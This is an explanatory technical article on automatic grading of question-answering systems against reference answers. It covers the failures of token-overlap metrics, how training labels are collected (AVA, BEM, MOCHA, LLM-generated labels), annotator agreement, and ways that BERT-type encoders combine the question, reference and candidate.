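# Learned scoring of question-answering systems against reference answers with pretrained Transformers

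## The grading task and why word overlap fails at it

A question-answering system takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer. To find out how often the answers are right, developers can ask people to mark them, but each new version of the system returns new answers that people must then mark. Automatic graders are meant to avoid this repeated work. Most of them compare the system's answer with a reference answer, which is an answer to the same question that people already know to be right. For a long time, graders mostly counted the words the two answers shared. Around 2020, researchers began to use answers that people had marked correct or incorrect to train Transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, to make the comparison.

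Vu and Moschitti (2021), in *AVA*, an early grader of this kind from Amazon, write the task as a function:

$$A(q, r, t) \rightarrow \{0, 1\}$$

Here q is the question, r is the reference answer and t is the candidate answer to be graded. An output of 1 means correct and 0 means incorrect. Averaging the outputs over a set of questions gives an estimate of system accuracy, the share of the system's answers that are correct. A scorer is any learned model that computes this function, usually by producing a number and applying a cut-off to it. It can err by calling a wrong answer correct (a false acceptance) or a right answer incorrect (a false rejection).

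The scorer does not have to know the answer, because the reference answer r supplies it. In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, Bulian, Buck and colleagues at Google (2022) trained a scorer called BEM (BERT matching). They argue that checking a candidate against a known answer is much simpler than answering the question, and conjecture that this is why their classifier does well.

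How much simpler the task is depends on what t looks like. Some systems extract a span, copying a few consecutive words from a passage. *SQuAD* (2016) introduced the best-known test for these systems, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Crowdworkers wrote more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and highlighted the answers in the text, so a typical reference is "Germany" or "19 October 1512". Other systems select a sentence. A search engine retrieves documents, a ranking model scores their sentences, and the system returns the top one. Researchers call this answer sentence selection, and AVA works in this setting. Large language models generate their answers, which can have any length and wording. Even a plain question has many right answers when whole sentences are allowed. For "When did Marlins start?", Vu and Moschitti list "In 1993", "They started in 1993" and a longer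 sentence about the Miami Marlins' first season, and any other text with the same information would also be correct.

The organisers of the first large evaluations met this problem as soon as TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference run by the US standards institute NIST, opened a question-answering track in 1999. In document retrieval, people's judgements are easy to reuse because each document has an identifier, so a program can check whether a later system returned a document that has already been judged. Answers have no such identifiers, and TREC's *Question Answering Collections* explains that two systems hardly ever return identical strings, and that a program cannot easily tell whether the difference between a new answer and a judged one affects correctness. Voorhees and Tice, who described the problem in 2000, offered answer patterns, which are text templates written for each question,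 and accepted any string that matched one. TREC calls this a partial solution. One limitation is that the patterns cannot detect when an answer is right by luck and the document returned with it does not support it.

### Exact match and token F1

More than twenty years later, as Bulian and colleagues note, the field still relied almost exclusively on two measures that compare the text of t with the text of r. The official SQuAD scoring script, which Hugging Face hosts, computes both. It first normalises the two strings by converting them to lower case, deleting punctuation, removing "a", "an" and "the", and collapsing extra spaces. Exact match is 1 if the results are identical and 0 otherwise.

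Token F1 gives partial credit. The script splits each string at the spaces into tokens (here simply words) and counts the tokens that the two have in common. Call that count c. Precision P is c divided by the number of tokens in t, recall R is c divided by the number in r, and token F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\text{token F1} = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2c}{|t|+|r|}$$

If a question has several references, the script keeps the highest value.

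One question from Bulian and colleagues is "Whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806?" The reference is "Napoleon's" and the candidate is "Napoleon". Normalisation deletes the apostrophe, leaving two different tokens, "napoleons" and "napoleon", so c is 0 and both measures score the correct answer 0.

Their opposite case comes from complexity theory, where NP and co-NP are two classes of computational problems. The question asks what people commonly believe about the relationship between them. The reference is "NP is not equal to co-NP" and the candidate is "P is not equal to NP", which is about a different pair of classes. After normalisation each string has six tokens, and they share five: "is", "not", "equal", "to" and "np". Precision and recall are both 5/6, so the wrong answer gets a token F1 of about 0.83 (the paper prints 0.84).

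The table lists these two pairs with others from the same paper. The last row comes from *AVA* (Vu and Moschitti, 2020), the preprint of the Amazon paper.

| Question | Reference r | Candidate t | Token F1 | Is t right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose army liberated Warsaw in 1806? | Napoleon's | Napoleon | 0 | yes |
| Did Tesla graduate from the university? | no | He never graduated from the university | 0 | yes |
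| How much will sea levels rise from 1990 to 2100? | 50–140 cm | 0.5–1.4 m | 0 | yes |
| Other than many sunny days, what is typical of the weather in Southern California? | infrequent rain | rain | 0.67 | no |
| What types of teachers are retiring the most? | secondary school teachers | secondary school | 0.80 | yes |
| What do people believe about NP and co-NP? | NP is not equal to co-NP | P is not equal to NP | 0.83 | no |
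| Who was the 43rd president of the USA? | George W. Bush | George H. W. Bush | 0.86 | no |

No token F1 cut-off separates the right answers from the wrong ones here. Any cut-off low enough to accept the teachers also accepts the wrong president, and three of the right answers score zero. The problem also arises away from the extremes of the scale. *SQuAD* mentions two human answers to one question, "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", and treats the difference as non-essential. Their token F1 is 0.67, the same as for "rain" against "infrequent rain", where the missing word reverses the meaning.

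People also lose points on these measures. The SQuAD paper measured human performance by treating one crowdworker's answer to each question as the candidate and the others' as references. Humans scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on token F1 over the test set, and the mismatches were mostly due to including or leaving out an unimportant phrase.

Bulian and colleagues had people rate answers from several systems on SQuAD, leaving out those that matched a reference answer exactly. The raters accepted 55% of the remaining answers. The researchers also found a sizeable share of right answers at every level of token F1 above zero. They conclude that token F1 gives a false impression of degrees of correctness, since an answer scoring 0.6 is not twice as correct as one scoring 0.3.

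Token F1 also has a structural fault, because it treats the candidate t and the reference r symmetrically, while correctness depends on which is which. Swapping them only swaps precision and recall, so the score stays the same. Suppose the reference answer to a question about Warsaw's rich flora is "location", and the candidate also explains what is special about the location. The candidate is better than the reference, but if the two were swapped, the candidate would omit something important.

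Longer answers make these problems worse. One of AVA's examples asks for the population of California. The reference is a sentence of about thirty words that gives slightly more than 39 million people and compares the state with Texas. The candidate describes decades of growth to 39.56 million in 2018. It answers the question, but its token F1 under the SQuAD rules, counted by hand, is only about 0.27, and part of that score comes from "of", "and" and "to". The number contributes nothing because deleting punctuation turns "39.56" into "3956", which doesn't match "39". The same rule makes "2.00" an exact match for "200". *PEDANTS* (2024), a paper on efficient answer grading, finds that token measures make more sense for systems that extract spans than for systems that generate text. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) report in *BERT-as-a-Judge* that rule-based grading of generated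 answers tracks human judgement poorly across 36 models and 15 tasks.

Exact match and token F1 are still used because they are free, fast and give the same result every time. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of what language models fail to recall, uses them to recheck results first obtained with a model as judge. Exact match gives lower scores than the judge because it rejects correct answers that contain extra words. The study splits Chinese and Japanese text into characters before counting, and notes that token F1 in those languages is therefore not comparable with token F1 in the others.

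### BLEU, BERTScore and the water in the body

Other fields have subtler ways of comparing two texts, and the classic example is BLEU. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues presented it in *BLEU* (2002) as a quick substitute for human judges of machine translation. It measures the proportion of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) that also appear in the reference, typically for n from 1 to 4. It then takes the geometric mean of the four proportions and penalises very short candidates.

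BLEU still compares surface forms. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, illustrate the trouble with the reference "people like foreign cars": BLEU is higher for "people like visiting places abroad" than for "consumers prefer imported cars". Their alternative uses BERT, a Transformer that Google researchers released in 2018, to turn every token into a vector that depends on the words around it. BERTScore pairs each token of the reference with the most similar token of the candidate, where similarity is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and averages:

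$$R_{\text{BERT}} = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{i \in r}\max_{j \in t}\cos(\mathbf{r}_i, \mathbf{t}_j)$$

Precision is computed in the other direction, from candidate to reference, and the final score is again a harmonic mean. "Imported" can now count as a near match for "foreign".

Vu and Moschitti use one example to explain why neither measure can establish whether an answer is correct. The question asks what percentage of the body is water, and the reference is "The percentage of water in the body is 60%". The candidate "Most of the human body is water, with an average of roughly 60%" is right, and "The percentage of water in the body is variable" is wrong. By hand count, token F1 is 0.56 for the right answer and 0.86 for the wrong one. The gap is wider for BLEU. The wrong answer shares seven of its eight two-word sequences with the reference, while the right answer shares only one of its twelve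 ("body is"). The right answer also shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU score on this pair alone, without smoothing, is zero.

Vu and Moschitti expect BERTScore to fail here too, since it wasn't trained to judge answers. This is plausible because the score is an average over tokens, and the wrong answer differs from the reference in one word out of nine. Zhang and colleagues offer a version that gives rare words more weight, which should help when the decisive word is a figure like "60%". It helps less when the decisive word is common and the wrong word appears in the same contexts, because such words tend to have similar vectors. *PEDANTS* lists "king" and "queen", "left" and "right", and "apple" and "pear" among the pairs that BERTScore wrongly rates as close. After training on answer correctness, a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, drew finer distinctions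 but still made mistakes of this kind. Against the human ratings of Bulian and colleagues, BERTScore did no better than token F1, and on their test pairs it did worse.

Both measures were designed to produce scores that rise and fall with human opinion of a translation. Such scores are enough to compare translation systems, but a grader of answers has to decide whether each answer is correct.

A better measure of similarity between t and r would still leave out the question. In the table, "secondary school" is a full answer in place of "secondary school teachers" because the question already contains the word "teachers". Bulian and colleagues point out that if the question were about schools, the same two strings would no longer be equivalent. In Vu and Moschitti's notation, match(t, r | q₁) can be true while match(t, r | q₂) is false. Exact match, token F1, BLEU and BERTScore depend only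 on t and r, so each gives the same score for both questions and must be wrong about one of them.

### Encoders and fine-tuning

A scorer therefore has to turn three texts into one number. Many scorers use a BERT-type encoder. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) cuts the input into word pieces, or tokens, and assigns each one a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the smaller model and 24 in the larger. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds to every token's vector a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens in the input, both before and after it. The network computes the weights from the vectors. If r and t are in the same input, the words of one can affect the vectors of the other from the first layer on. BERTScore, by contrast, encodes the two texts separately and compares them only at the end.

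Before training the network on any particular task, its developers pretrain it on plain text without human labels, in BERT's case about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. They select 15% of the word pieces, hide most of those, and train the network to predict the originals from the context. They also show it two passages at a time and train it to tell whether the second followed the first in the original text.

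BERT's input always begins with an extra token named CLS, for "classification", and a separator token divides one text from the next. After the last layer, the vector at the CLS position (768 numbers in the smaller model) serves as a summary of the whole input. Fine-tuning adds a classification layer on top, a matrix W with one row per label. If C is the CLS vector, the probabilities of the labels are

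$$\text{softmax}(CW^{\top})$$

where softmax rescales the outputs so that they are positive and sum to 1. For the two labels "correct" and "incorrect" this comes to 1,536 new weights, next to 110 million pretrained ones. Training on labelled examples then adjusts all of them, old and new, to raise the probability of the label that each example carries. This is cheap: Devlin and colleagues put every result in their paper within an hour's work for one of Google's Cloud TPU machines, starting from the pretrained network.

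Devlin and colleagues warn that the CLS vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of fast classifiers, cites work showing that the vector remains a bottleneck even after fine-tuning, because it discards useful information held in other tokens and the middle layers. BERT's input format also fits only two texts, but grading involves three, and designers of scorers have solved this in different ways.

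An encoder scorer is a pretrained Transformer encoder fine-tuned to output one correctness score from the question, the reference answer and the answer being graded. The main alternative is a generative judge, a language model that takes the same three texts as input and generates a verdict in words.

### Measuring the scorer

The usual way to evaluate a scorer is to compare its verdicts with people's. Suppose people mark 100 candidate answers and find 60 right and 40 wrong. A scorer accepts 62 of them as correct, including 54 that people marked right. It has made 8 false acceptances and 6 false rejections. Its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that agree with people's, is 86%. Its precision, the share of the answers it accepts that people marked right, is 54 out of 62, or 87%. Its recall, the share of the right answers that it accepts, is 54 out of 60, or 90%. Its classification F1, the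 harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 89%.

Classification F1 can be misleading because it ignores wrong answers that the scorer correctly rejects. In the same example, a scorer that called every answer correct would have an accuracy of 60% but a classification F1 of 75%.

Papers use "F1" for two measures that are easy to confuse. Token F1 measures how many words one candidate answer shares with one reference. Classification F1 measures how well a scorer's verdicts over many candidates predict people's verdicts. Both are the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The 86.8% for humans in *SQuAD* is a token F1, and the 74.7% that Vu and Moschitti report as AVA's best result on single answers is a classification F1, so the two figures cannot be compared.

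## Where the training labels come from

To fine-tune a scorer, developers need many labeled triples of question, reference answer and candidate answer. Some developers have reused answers that people had already marked for another purpose. Others have paid people to compare candidates with references, or have had a large language model make the comparison. The definition of a correct answer differs between methods, and the scorer learns whichever one its labels reflect.

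### Pairing answers to the same question

AVA's labels come from WQA (Web-based Question Answering), a dataset that Amazon's Alexa AI group built for answer sentence selection. Vu and Moschitti collected questions from the web, and a search engine retrieved up to 1,000 pages for each. Ranking models then scored the sentences in those pages, and human judges marked the top sentences as correct or incorrect. In the preprint, Vu and Moschitti list the same counts under another name and put the number of marked sentences at 100 per question.

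The judges saw a question and a sentence, but no reference answer. Vu and Moschitti turned the marks into triples afterwards with a simple rule. Let $C_q$ be the set of correct answers to question q, and $\overline{C}_q$ the set of incorrect ones. Then

$$\text{positives} = \{(q, r, t) : r \in C_q,\ t \in C_q,\ r \neq t\}$$

$$\text{negatives} = \{(q, r, t) : r \in C_q,\ t \in \overline{C}_q\}$$

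In each triple, the reference is a correct answer and the candidate is any other answer to the same question. The triple takes the label that the judge gave the candidate. Questions with fewer than two correct answers produce no positive examples, so the rule excludes them.

Suppose people have marked 4 answers to a question as correct and 6 as incorrect. Each correct answer can be the reference for the 3 other correct ones, which gives 4 × 3 = 12 positives. Each pair of correct answers gives two triples because either answer can be the reference. Each correct answer can also be the reference for the 6 incorrect ones, which gives 4 × 6 = 24 negatives, so the 10 human judgements produce 36 training examples in total.

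A question with c correct answers among n candidates gives c(n − 1) triples, because each correct answer serves as the reference for all the other candidates. WQA's training set has 262 questions, of which 245 have at least two correct answers. Those 245 have 5,382 correct answers in total. With 100 candidates per question, this would give 5,382 × 99 = 532,818 triples. Vu and Moschitti report 533,659, of which 183,894 are positive and 349,765 are negative.

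The half a million training triples get their labels from about 26,000 human judgements, each of which labels about 20 triples. The triples come from only 245 questions, with an average of almost 2,200 each. Some questions weigh much more than others, since one with 50 correct answers gives 2,450 positive triples and one with two correct answers gives 2. About 34% of the training triples are positive, compared with 52% of the test triples, which come from 281 questions.

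More questions do not help if each has few correct answers. In the preprint, Vu and Moschitti applied the same rule to Natural Questions, a Google dataset that pairs questions with Wikipedia pages. They counted a sentence as correct if it lay in the passage annotators had chosen and contained the short answer they had marked. This gave 2,360 usable questions and 459,013 triples, but only 26,100 positives, because the average question had fewer than three correct sentences. The design that reached a classification F1 of 0.75 after training on WQA reached only 0.42 on the same test set after training on these triples. The WQA set has seven times as many positives and comes from the same collection as the test questions. Both are more likely causes of the gap than the set's size, which Vu and Moschitti gave as the reason, because the WQA set is only 16% larger.

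The pairing rule assumes that one correct answer is evidence for another. This holds for "When did Marlins start?", where every right answer contains the year 1993. It fails for one of the preprint's examples, which asks what causes left arm pain. Tension from anxiety and a muscular problem in the neck are both valid answers, but neither supports the other. *SQUARE* (Gabburo, Garg and colleagues, 2023), a later paper from Amazon, gives the example "What is a band?", which can be correctly answered as a strip of material or a group of musicians. Under AVA's rule these two answers form a positive triple in both directions, although the first is no evidence that the second is right.

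The label in AVA's data therefore depends only on q and t, so replacing r with a different correct answer never changes it. A scorer with enough knowledge of its own could predict every label correctly without r.

Gabburo and colleagues train on a different public dataset that is also called WQA, so results "on WQA" in the two papers are about different data. Their dataset has 149,513 questions with about 15 marked candidates each.

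### Rating whether one answer can replace another

For BEM, Bulian and colleagues paid people to compare the two answers directly. They first defined the relation that the raters should look for, which they call answer equivalence. Given a question q and a passage that contains the answers, t is a good answer in place of r if two conditions hold:

- t contains at least the relevant information that r contains, and omits none of it;
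- t contains no misleading or excessive superfluous information that is absent from r.

A rater sees the question, the Wikipedia passage, the reference (as the "first answer") and the candidate (as the "second answer"). Up to four yes-or-no questions follow, in this order:

1. Is the second answer completely different? A "yes" ends the rating.
2. Would the second answer, in place of the first, tell the person asking at least as much, without leaving out anything important or adding anything misleading or superfluous? A "yes" ends the rating here too.
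3. Does the second answer remove important information?
4. Does it add misleading or excessive superfluous information?

The candidate counts as equivalent if the rater answers no to question 1 and yes to question 2. Questions 3 and 4 only record what was wrong with a candidate that failed. In early rounds, the researchers used a much shorter question 2, whether the second answer could be used in place of the first, and raters were often confused about the details. They also kept the word "equivalent" out of the questions so that raters wouldn't interpret it differently.

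Despite its name, the relation is asymmetric, as correctness is in the example of Warsaw's flora. For a question about acquired immunodeficiency, raters accepted "HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication" in place of "HIV/AIDS", but the reverse substitution would fail the first condition. AVA's rule would label both orders correct. BEM agreed with the raters on 89.7% of the test examples, but a symmetrised version agreed on only 84.6%.

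The raters also needed realistic candidate answers, including plausible wrong ones. A model that has trained on a question will often repeat the reference answer, so Bulian and colleagues split SQuAD's training questions at random into five parts and trained five models, each on four of the parts. Each model answered the questions in the part it had not seen. Raters judged every answer that did not match the reference exactly, which gave 9,090 training examples with one rating each.

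For development and testing, the candidates came from three other systems (BiDAF, XLNet and Luke) answering SQuAD's development questions, which can have up to six reference answers each. The researchers dropped candidates that matched any of the references and paired each remaining one with every reference answer for its question. This produced 8,565 examples and 14,170 ratings, bringing the whole dataset to 17,655 examples and 23,260 ratings.

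Raters judged 55% of the candidate answers equivalent to the reference overall, but the rate varied a good deal by source. They accepted 69.9% of the candidates for SQuAD's training questions. Among the other systems' inexact answers, they accepted 67% of Luke's and 66% of XLNet's but only 40% of BiDAF's. Luke and XLNet held the top two places on SQuAD's leaderboard at the time, and BiDAF was 52nd. Stronger systems' answers that differ from the reference are more often harmless rewordings of it.

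All these systems copy their answers from the passage, so any details they add beyond the reference are usually true. A language model can add a false middle name or exact date, and BEM's training data contains almost no such answers. In a small experiment, Bulian and colleagues found that BEM generally accepts them, although the second condition in their definition forbids misleading additions.

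### Scores from 1 to 5

A yes-or-no label puts an answer that is nearly right in the same class as one that is plainly wrong. *MOCHA* (Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2020) instead collected graded scores for systems that answer questions about a given passage. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, read the passage, the question q, the reference answer r and the candidate answer t, then scored how closely t captures the same information as r, from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (perfect).

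In one example, the question is why two men fought and the reference is "Over the affection of Abigail". The candidate "They fight over Barabas's daughter" scored 5, because the passage identifies Abigail as Barabas's daughter. In another, the reference is "They are watching the Olympics". The candidate "The Olympics are watching" uses almost the same words but scored 2.

MOCHA has 41,399 candidates for 14,696 pairs of question and reference, drawn from six existing datasets:

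| Dataset | What the questions are about | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA | film scripts and book summaries | 10,068 |
| SocialIQA | short social situations | 9,953 |
| MCScript | simple stories | 9,597 |
| CosmosQA | blog posts on everyday events | 6,733 |
| Quoref | who or what a phrase in Wikipedia refers to | 4,112 |
| DROP | numbers and events in Wikipedia | 936 |

SocialIQA, MCScript and CosmosQA are multiple-choice tests, and Chen and colleagues used the correct option as the reference answer. Workers had to pass a test on ten candidates to take part, and earned 40 cents for every ten they scored. The whole collection cost about $6,000. Each training candidate has one score, while those for development and testing have two or three, which the researchers averaged.

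Many of the candidate answers came from GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and others from back-translation, which paraphrases a text by translating it into another language and back. GPT-2 mostly failed at the commonsense questions in CosmosQA and SocialIQA, so most of the perfect scores on those datasets went to back-translations. A scorer can do well on such data by distinguishing paraphrases from a weak model's attempts, which is easier than distinguishing a right answer from a plausible wrong one.

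Chen and colleagues warn that a scorer might seem accurate on these candidates but score poorly as systems improve. As a harder test, they wrote 200 pairs of candidates that differ in only one respect. In one pair, the question is how to describe Taylor, who has given Kendall a raise and a promotion. "Taylor appreciates Kendall" scores 5 and "Kendall appreciates Taylor" scores 1.

DROP has so few candidates because the researchers removed every case where the reference and candidate were both numbers. They had found that two unequal numbers always meant a wrong answer, so they didn't need to pay for judgements of these cases. But this also removed the plainest examples of a wrong number from the training data. That may be part of the reason their scorer later gave "19" almost the top score on a NarrativeQA question whose reference was "18".

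### Labels from a language model

At MOCHA's rate of pay, a million human judgements would cost $40,000. For BERT-as-a-Judge, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues obtained about a million synthetic labels, which are judgements of correctness made by a large language model instead of a person. They had 36 open-weight language models, with 135 million to 70 billion parameters, answer questions from standard benchmarks. The training set draws on seven of these benchmarks: three multiple-choice tests (MMLU, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge), two tests with answers in a passage (SQuAD-v2 and HotpotQA) and two sets of mathematics problems (GSM8K and MATH). They balanced the examples across the three task types and the models.

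Nemotron-Super-v1.5, a language model from NVIDIA, then labelled every triple. Its prompt contains the question, the reference, the candidate and an instruction to accept the candidate only if its final answer is semantically equivalent to the reference with respect to the question. The model must ignore any reasoning or explanation in the candidate, use no outside knowledge, and end with "True" or "False".

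To check the labels, 11 people independently judged a random sample of the answers, for a total of 3,212 annotations. They agreed with Nemotron on 97.5% of them, and on no benchmark did agreement fall below 96%. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues went through the 80 disagreements:

| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| The answer was ambiguous and could be judged either way | 33% |
| A long answer with several intermediate results confused the model | 22% |
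| The person misread something | 19% |
| The model misread something | 17% |
| The difference in meaning was very fine | 9% |

Plain misreadings by the model thus account for about 14 of the 3,212 cases, fewer than people's own.

The paper also uses the check to estimate how a scorer would do against human labels when researchers have measured it only against synthetic ones. Let $A_S$ be the share of the scorer's verdicts that match the synthetic labels, $A_H$ the share that would match people's, and ρ the rate at which the two kinds of label agree. With only two possible verdicts, the scorer matches the person in two situations: when all three agree, and when the scorer and the person both differ from the synthetic label. If the scorer's mismatches are independent of the labeller's, then

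$$A_H = \rho A_S + (1-\rho)(1-A_S)$$

With ρ = 0.975, a scorer that matches 90% of the synthetic labels would match 88% of people's. The independence assumed here is doubtful for a scorer trained on Nemotron's labels, since it can learn Nemotron's errors. But even if the scorer matched Nemotron's label in every case where people disagreed with it, it would still match people 87.5% of the time, provided that the 97.5% agreement between Nemotron and people holds beyond the sample.

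### What "correct" means in each dataset

*How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) sorts answers into eight classes, from an exact repeat of the reference to a contradiction of it. The datasets differ on two of these classes.

One class covers correct answers that differ from the reference. The paper's example is "Name three cities in Europe". If the reference is "Paris, Rome and Berlin", then "Madrid, Vienna and Oslo" is just as good. AVA's data would label it correct, since a judge would mark it as answering the question. Under answer equivalence, it fails the first rating question because it is completely different from the reference. MOCHA's workers would have to score it low because it captures none of the information in the reference, and Nemotron's instructions would also lead to a rejection.

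Tying labels to the reference hardly matters for questions with one right answer, which make up most of SQuAD. When a question has many right answers, a scorer trained on such labels learns to reject some of them and therefore underestimates a system's accuracy. AVA's labels avoid this error, but they produce training examples in which the reference is no use for judging the answer.

The other class is for answers that contain the right answer together with a false or unsupported claim. Yotkova and colleagues rank these below answers that are merely incomplete, and raters who follow the definition of Bulian and colleagues would reject them if the addition is misleading. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), a study of automated judges, has a much more lenient guideline. Its annotators accept a response that contains one of the references, and need not check the other claims unless they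 are so irrational that they spoil the whole answer. Nemotron's prompt is similarly lenient, since only the final answer counts. Vu and Moschitti do not describe a rule for such cases, so WQA's judges may have decided them differently.

A scorer trained on one kind of label does not transfer easily to another. Gabburo and colleagues trained a scorer on the larger WQA, where the label means that a sentence answers the question, and tested it on BEM's equivalence data. It reached 57.2% accuracy, compared with 89.7% for BEM and about 55% for rejecting every candidate. After further training on BEM's own data, the same scorer reached 90.8%. The difference in labels may not explain the whole gap, because the scorer had learned from whole sentences with several references, while BEM's data has short phrases with a single reference.

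### How far annotators agree

A scorer can only learn what its annotators apply consistently. The simplest measure of consistency is raw agreement, the share of cases in which two people give the same answer. It has a weakness, which is that people who label at random also agree some of the time. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement $D_o$ with the disagreement $D_e$ that chance would produce:

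$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In BEM's data, two ratings of the same example agree 92% of the time, so $D_o$ is 0.08. Most of the repeated ratings are for XLNet's answers, and about 56% of the ratings for that system are "equivalent". Two ratings drawn at random would therefore differ in about 49% of cases (2 × 0.56 × 0.44). This gives an alpha of 0.84, the figure Bulian and colleagues report.

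The same raw agreement can mean much less when nearly all the answers are right. If 95% of the ratings were "equivalent", random pairs would differ only 9.5% of the time, and 92% agreement would give an alpha of 0.16. *Revisiting NLI* (2025), a paper on low-cost ways to grade language models' answers, mentions this effect. Three people judged each answer, and raw agreement was generally above 95%, but chance-corrected agreement was lower wherever almost every answer fell into one category.

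Giving annotators more training does not seem to remove their disagreement. For *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a study of language models as judges, three paid experts graded each of 1,994 answers after a pilot phase of 350 tasks. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.79, no higher than the average for MOCHA's online workers. The tasks differ, so the comparison is rough.

| Labels | Who is compared | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
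|---|---|---|---|
| Bulian and colleagues, equivalent or not | person with person | 92% | alpha 0.84 |
| Chen and colleagues, 1 to 5 | person with person | not given | alpha 0.71 to 0.92, average 0.82 |
| *Judge's Verdict*, graded | person with person | not given | alpha 0.79 |
| Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, true or false | person with model | 97.5% | not given |
| Yotkova and colleagues, eight classes | person with model | not given | kappa 0.78 |

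Kappa is a similar correction for two raters. The last two rows show how well a model's labels match people's, so the 97.5% is not evidence that people agree with each other more on these benchmarks than on SQuAD.

Disagreement between raters matters most when each example has only one rating, as in the training sets of BEM and MOCHA. Pairs of BEM's raters disagree 8% of the time. If the raters make mistakes independently and at the same rate, each departs from the consensus about 4% of the time, and about 4% of BEM's training labels would be wrong.

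AVA has no usable figure for annotator agreement. Vu and Moschitti say agreement is "lower than 25%" to show that their scorer's results are impressive, but they do not name the measure. It is very unlikely to be raw agreement, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. It may be a chance-corrected figure or the rate of disagreement. Gabburo and colleagues also call agreement on whole-sentence answers poor, but give no number. Even a clear figure would not set a ceiling on how well a scorer could do, because the annotators had no reference answer and the scorer does.

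## How encoders combine question, reference and candidate

For AVA, Vu and Moschitti tried several ways of fitting the question, reference and candidate into the two-text input of BERT-type encoders. Their example about the population of California illustrates each one. The reference r gives slightly more than 39 million and the candidate t gives 39.56 million, so a good scorer should label t correct.

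### A baseline that counts words

The simplest of AVA's designs has no Transformer in it. It needs a fourth text, a short answer s (here "39 million"), which costs extra annotation, and it reduces the four texts to four numbers:

- x₁ is 1 if t contains s, and 0 otherwise;
- x₂ = sim(r, t);
- x₃ = sim(r, q);
- x₄ = sim(q, t).

Here sim(a, b) is the token F1 of texts a and b. For California, a hand count under the SQuAD rules gives x = (0, 0.27, 0.23, 0.23). The first number is 0 because t contains "39.56 million", not the exact string "39 million". A support vector machine, a standard two-class classifier, learns one weight per feature. The scorer accepts t if the weighted sum w · x exceeds a cut-off.

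If t had given the population as 12 million, all four numbers would not have changed, so no choice of weights could separate the right answer from the wrong one. This baseline reached a classification F1 of 0.400 on AVA's test set.

### A0: one encoder per pair

The next design, A0, keeps to the two-text format and uses three encoders. One takes (q, r), one takes (q, t) and one takes (r, t). Each is a separate copy of RoBERTa-Base, and each turns its pair into a vector of 768 numbers. A0 joins the three vectors end to end into a single vector x of 2,304 numbers, and a final layer computes

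$$A(x) = W^{\top}x + b$$

Fine-tuning adjusts W, b and all three encoders together.

In the California example, the (q, t) encoder can detect that t states a population, but it has no reference figure to compare it with. The (r, t) encoder can match "39 million people" with "39.56 million people", but without the question it can't determine that this comparison is the one that matters. The model combines the three results only in the final layer.

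That layer is linear, so it just adds up a contribution from each vector. The score for "correct" therefore has the form

$$S(q, r, t) = f(q, r) + g(q, t) + h(r, t)$$

and no term depends on all three texts. This puts some cases out of reach. Take the questions "Where was Ann born?" and "When was Ann born?", and two references that are about two different Anns. The table shows which of the questions each candidate answers correctly, given each reference.

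| | t₁: Rome, 1948 | t₂: Milan, 1950 |
|---|---|---|
| r₁: Rome, 1950 | where | when |
| r₂: Milan, 1948 | when | where |

For the "where" question, the scores of (r₁, t₁) and (r₂, t₂) must both be above the cut-off, and the other two must be below it. Add the first two scores and subtract the other two. The f and g terms cancel, which leaves

$$h(r_1,t_1) + h(r_2,t_2) - h(r_1,t_2) - h(r_2,t_1)$$

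and this has to be positive. For the "when" question the same quantity has to be negative. Since h does not depend on the question, A0 must get at least one of the eight cases wrong, however long it trains.

With all three pairs, A0 reached a classification F1 of 0.681, which is far above the baseline but about the same as the 0.68 that accepting every candidate would give on this test set.

### A1: joining the texts

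A1 puts the question q, the reference r and the candidate t into the same encoder. To stay within the two-text format, it joins two of them into one string, written with the symbol ∘, and pairs that string with the third. The three possible inputs are (q, r ∘ t), (r, q ∘ t) and (t, q ∘ r). In (r, q ∘ t), the first slot holds the reference, and the second holds the question, such as "What is the population of California?", followed directly by the candidate.

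The vector for "39.56" in t can now depend on "population" in q and "39 million" in r before the encoder produces any summary. The encoder outputs one vector of 768 numbers, which goes into the same kind of final layer as before. The argument against A0 does not apply because the encoder is not a sum of pairwise parts.

The three arrangements contain the same words but give different results. The best, (r, q ∘ t), reached 0.738, while (q, r ∘ t) reached only 0.701. Vu and Moschitti conclude that the question has to be joined to the candidate or to the reference. A simpler explanation may be that (q, r ∘ t) has no separator between the reference and the candidate, so the encoder has to infer from the wording which claims are known to be true. In the other two arrangements, a separator divides the reference from the candidate, and the question mark usually shows where the question ends.

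Vu and Moschitti also combined arrangements, using a separate encoder for each. The final layer takes the concatenated vectors as input, as in A0. The best combination, (r, q ∘ t) with (t, q ∘ r), reached 0.745.

### A2: peer attention

In the combined version of A1, the encoders still work independently until the final layer. Vu and Moschitti introduced peer attention to let them exchange information earlier. Call the two inputs a and b. For California, a is (r, q ∘ t) and b is (t, q ∘ r). The computation has two passes:

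1. One encoder processes a and another processes b. Their CLS vectors are $h_a$ and $h_b$.
2. A third encoder processes a again, this time with $h_b$ as an additional input that its tokens can attend to. A fourth processes b again with $h_a$. Their CLS vectors are $h'_a$ and $h'_b$.

The final layer receives all four vectors, or 3,072 numbers:

$$x = [\,h_a;\ h'_a;\ h_b;\ h'_b\,]$$

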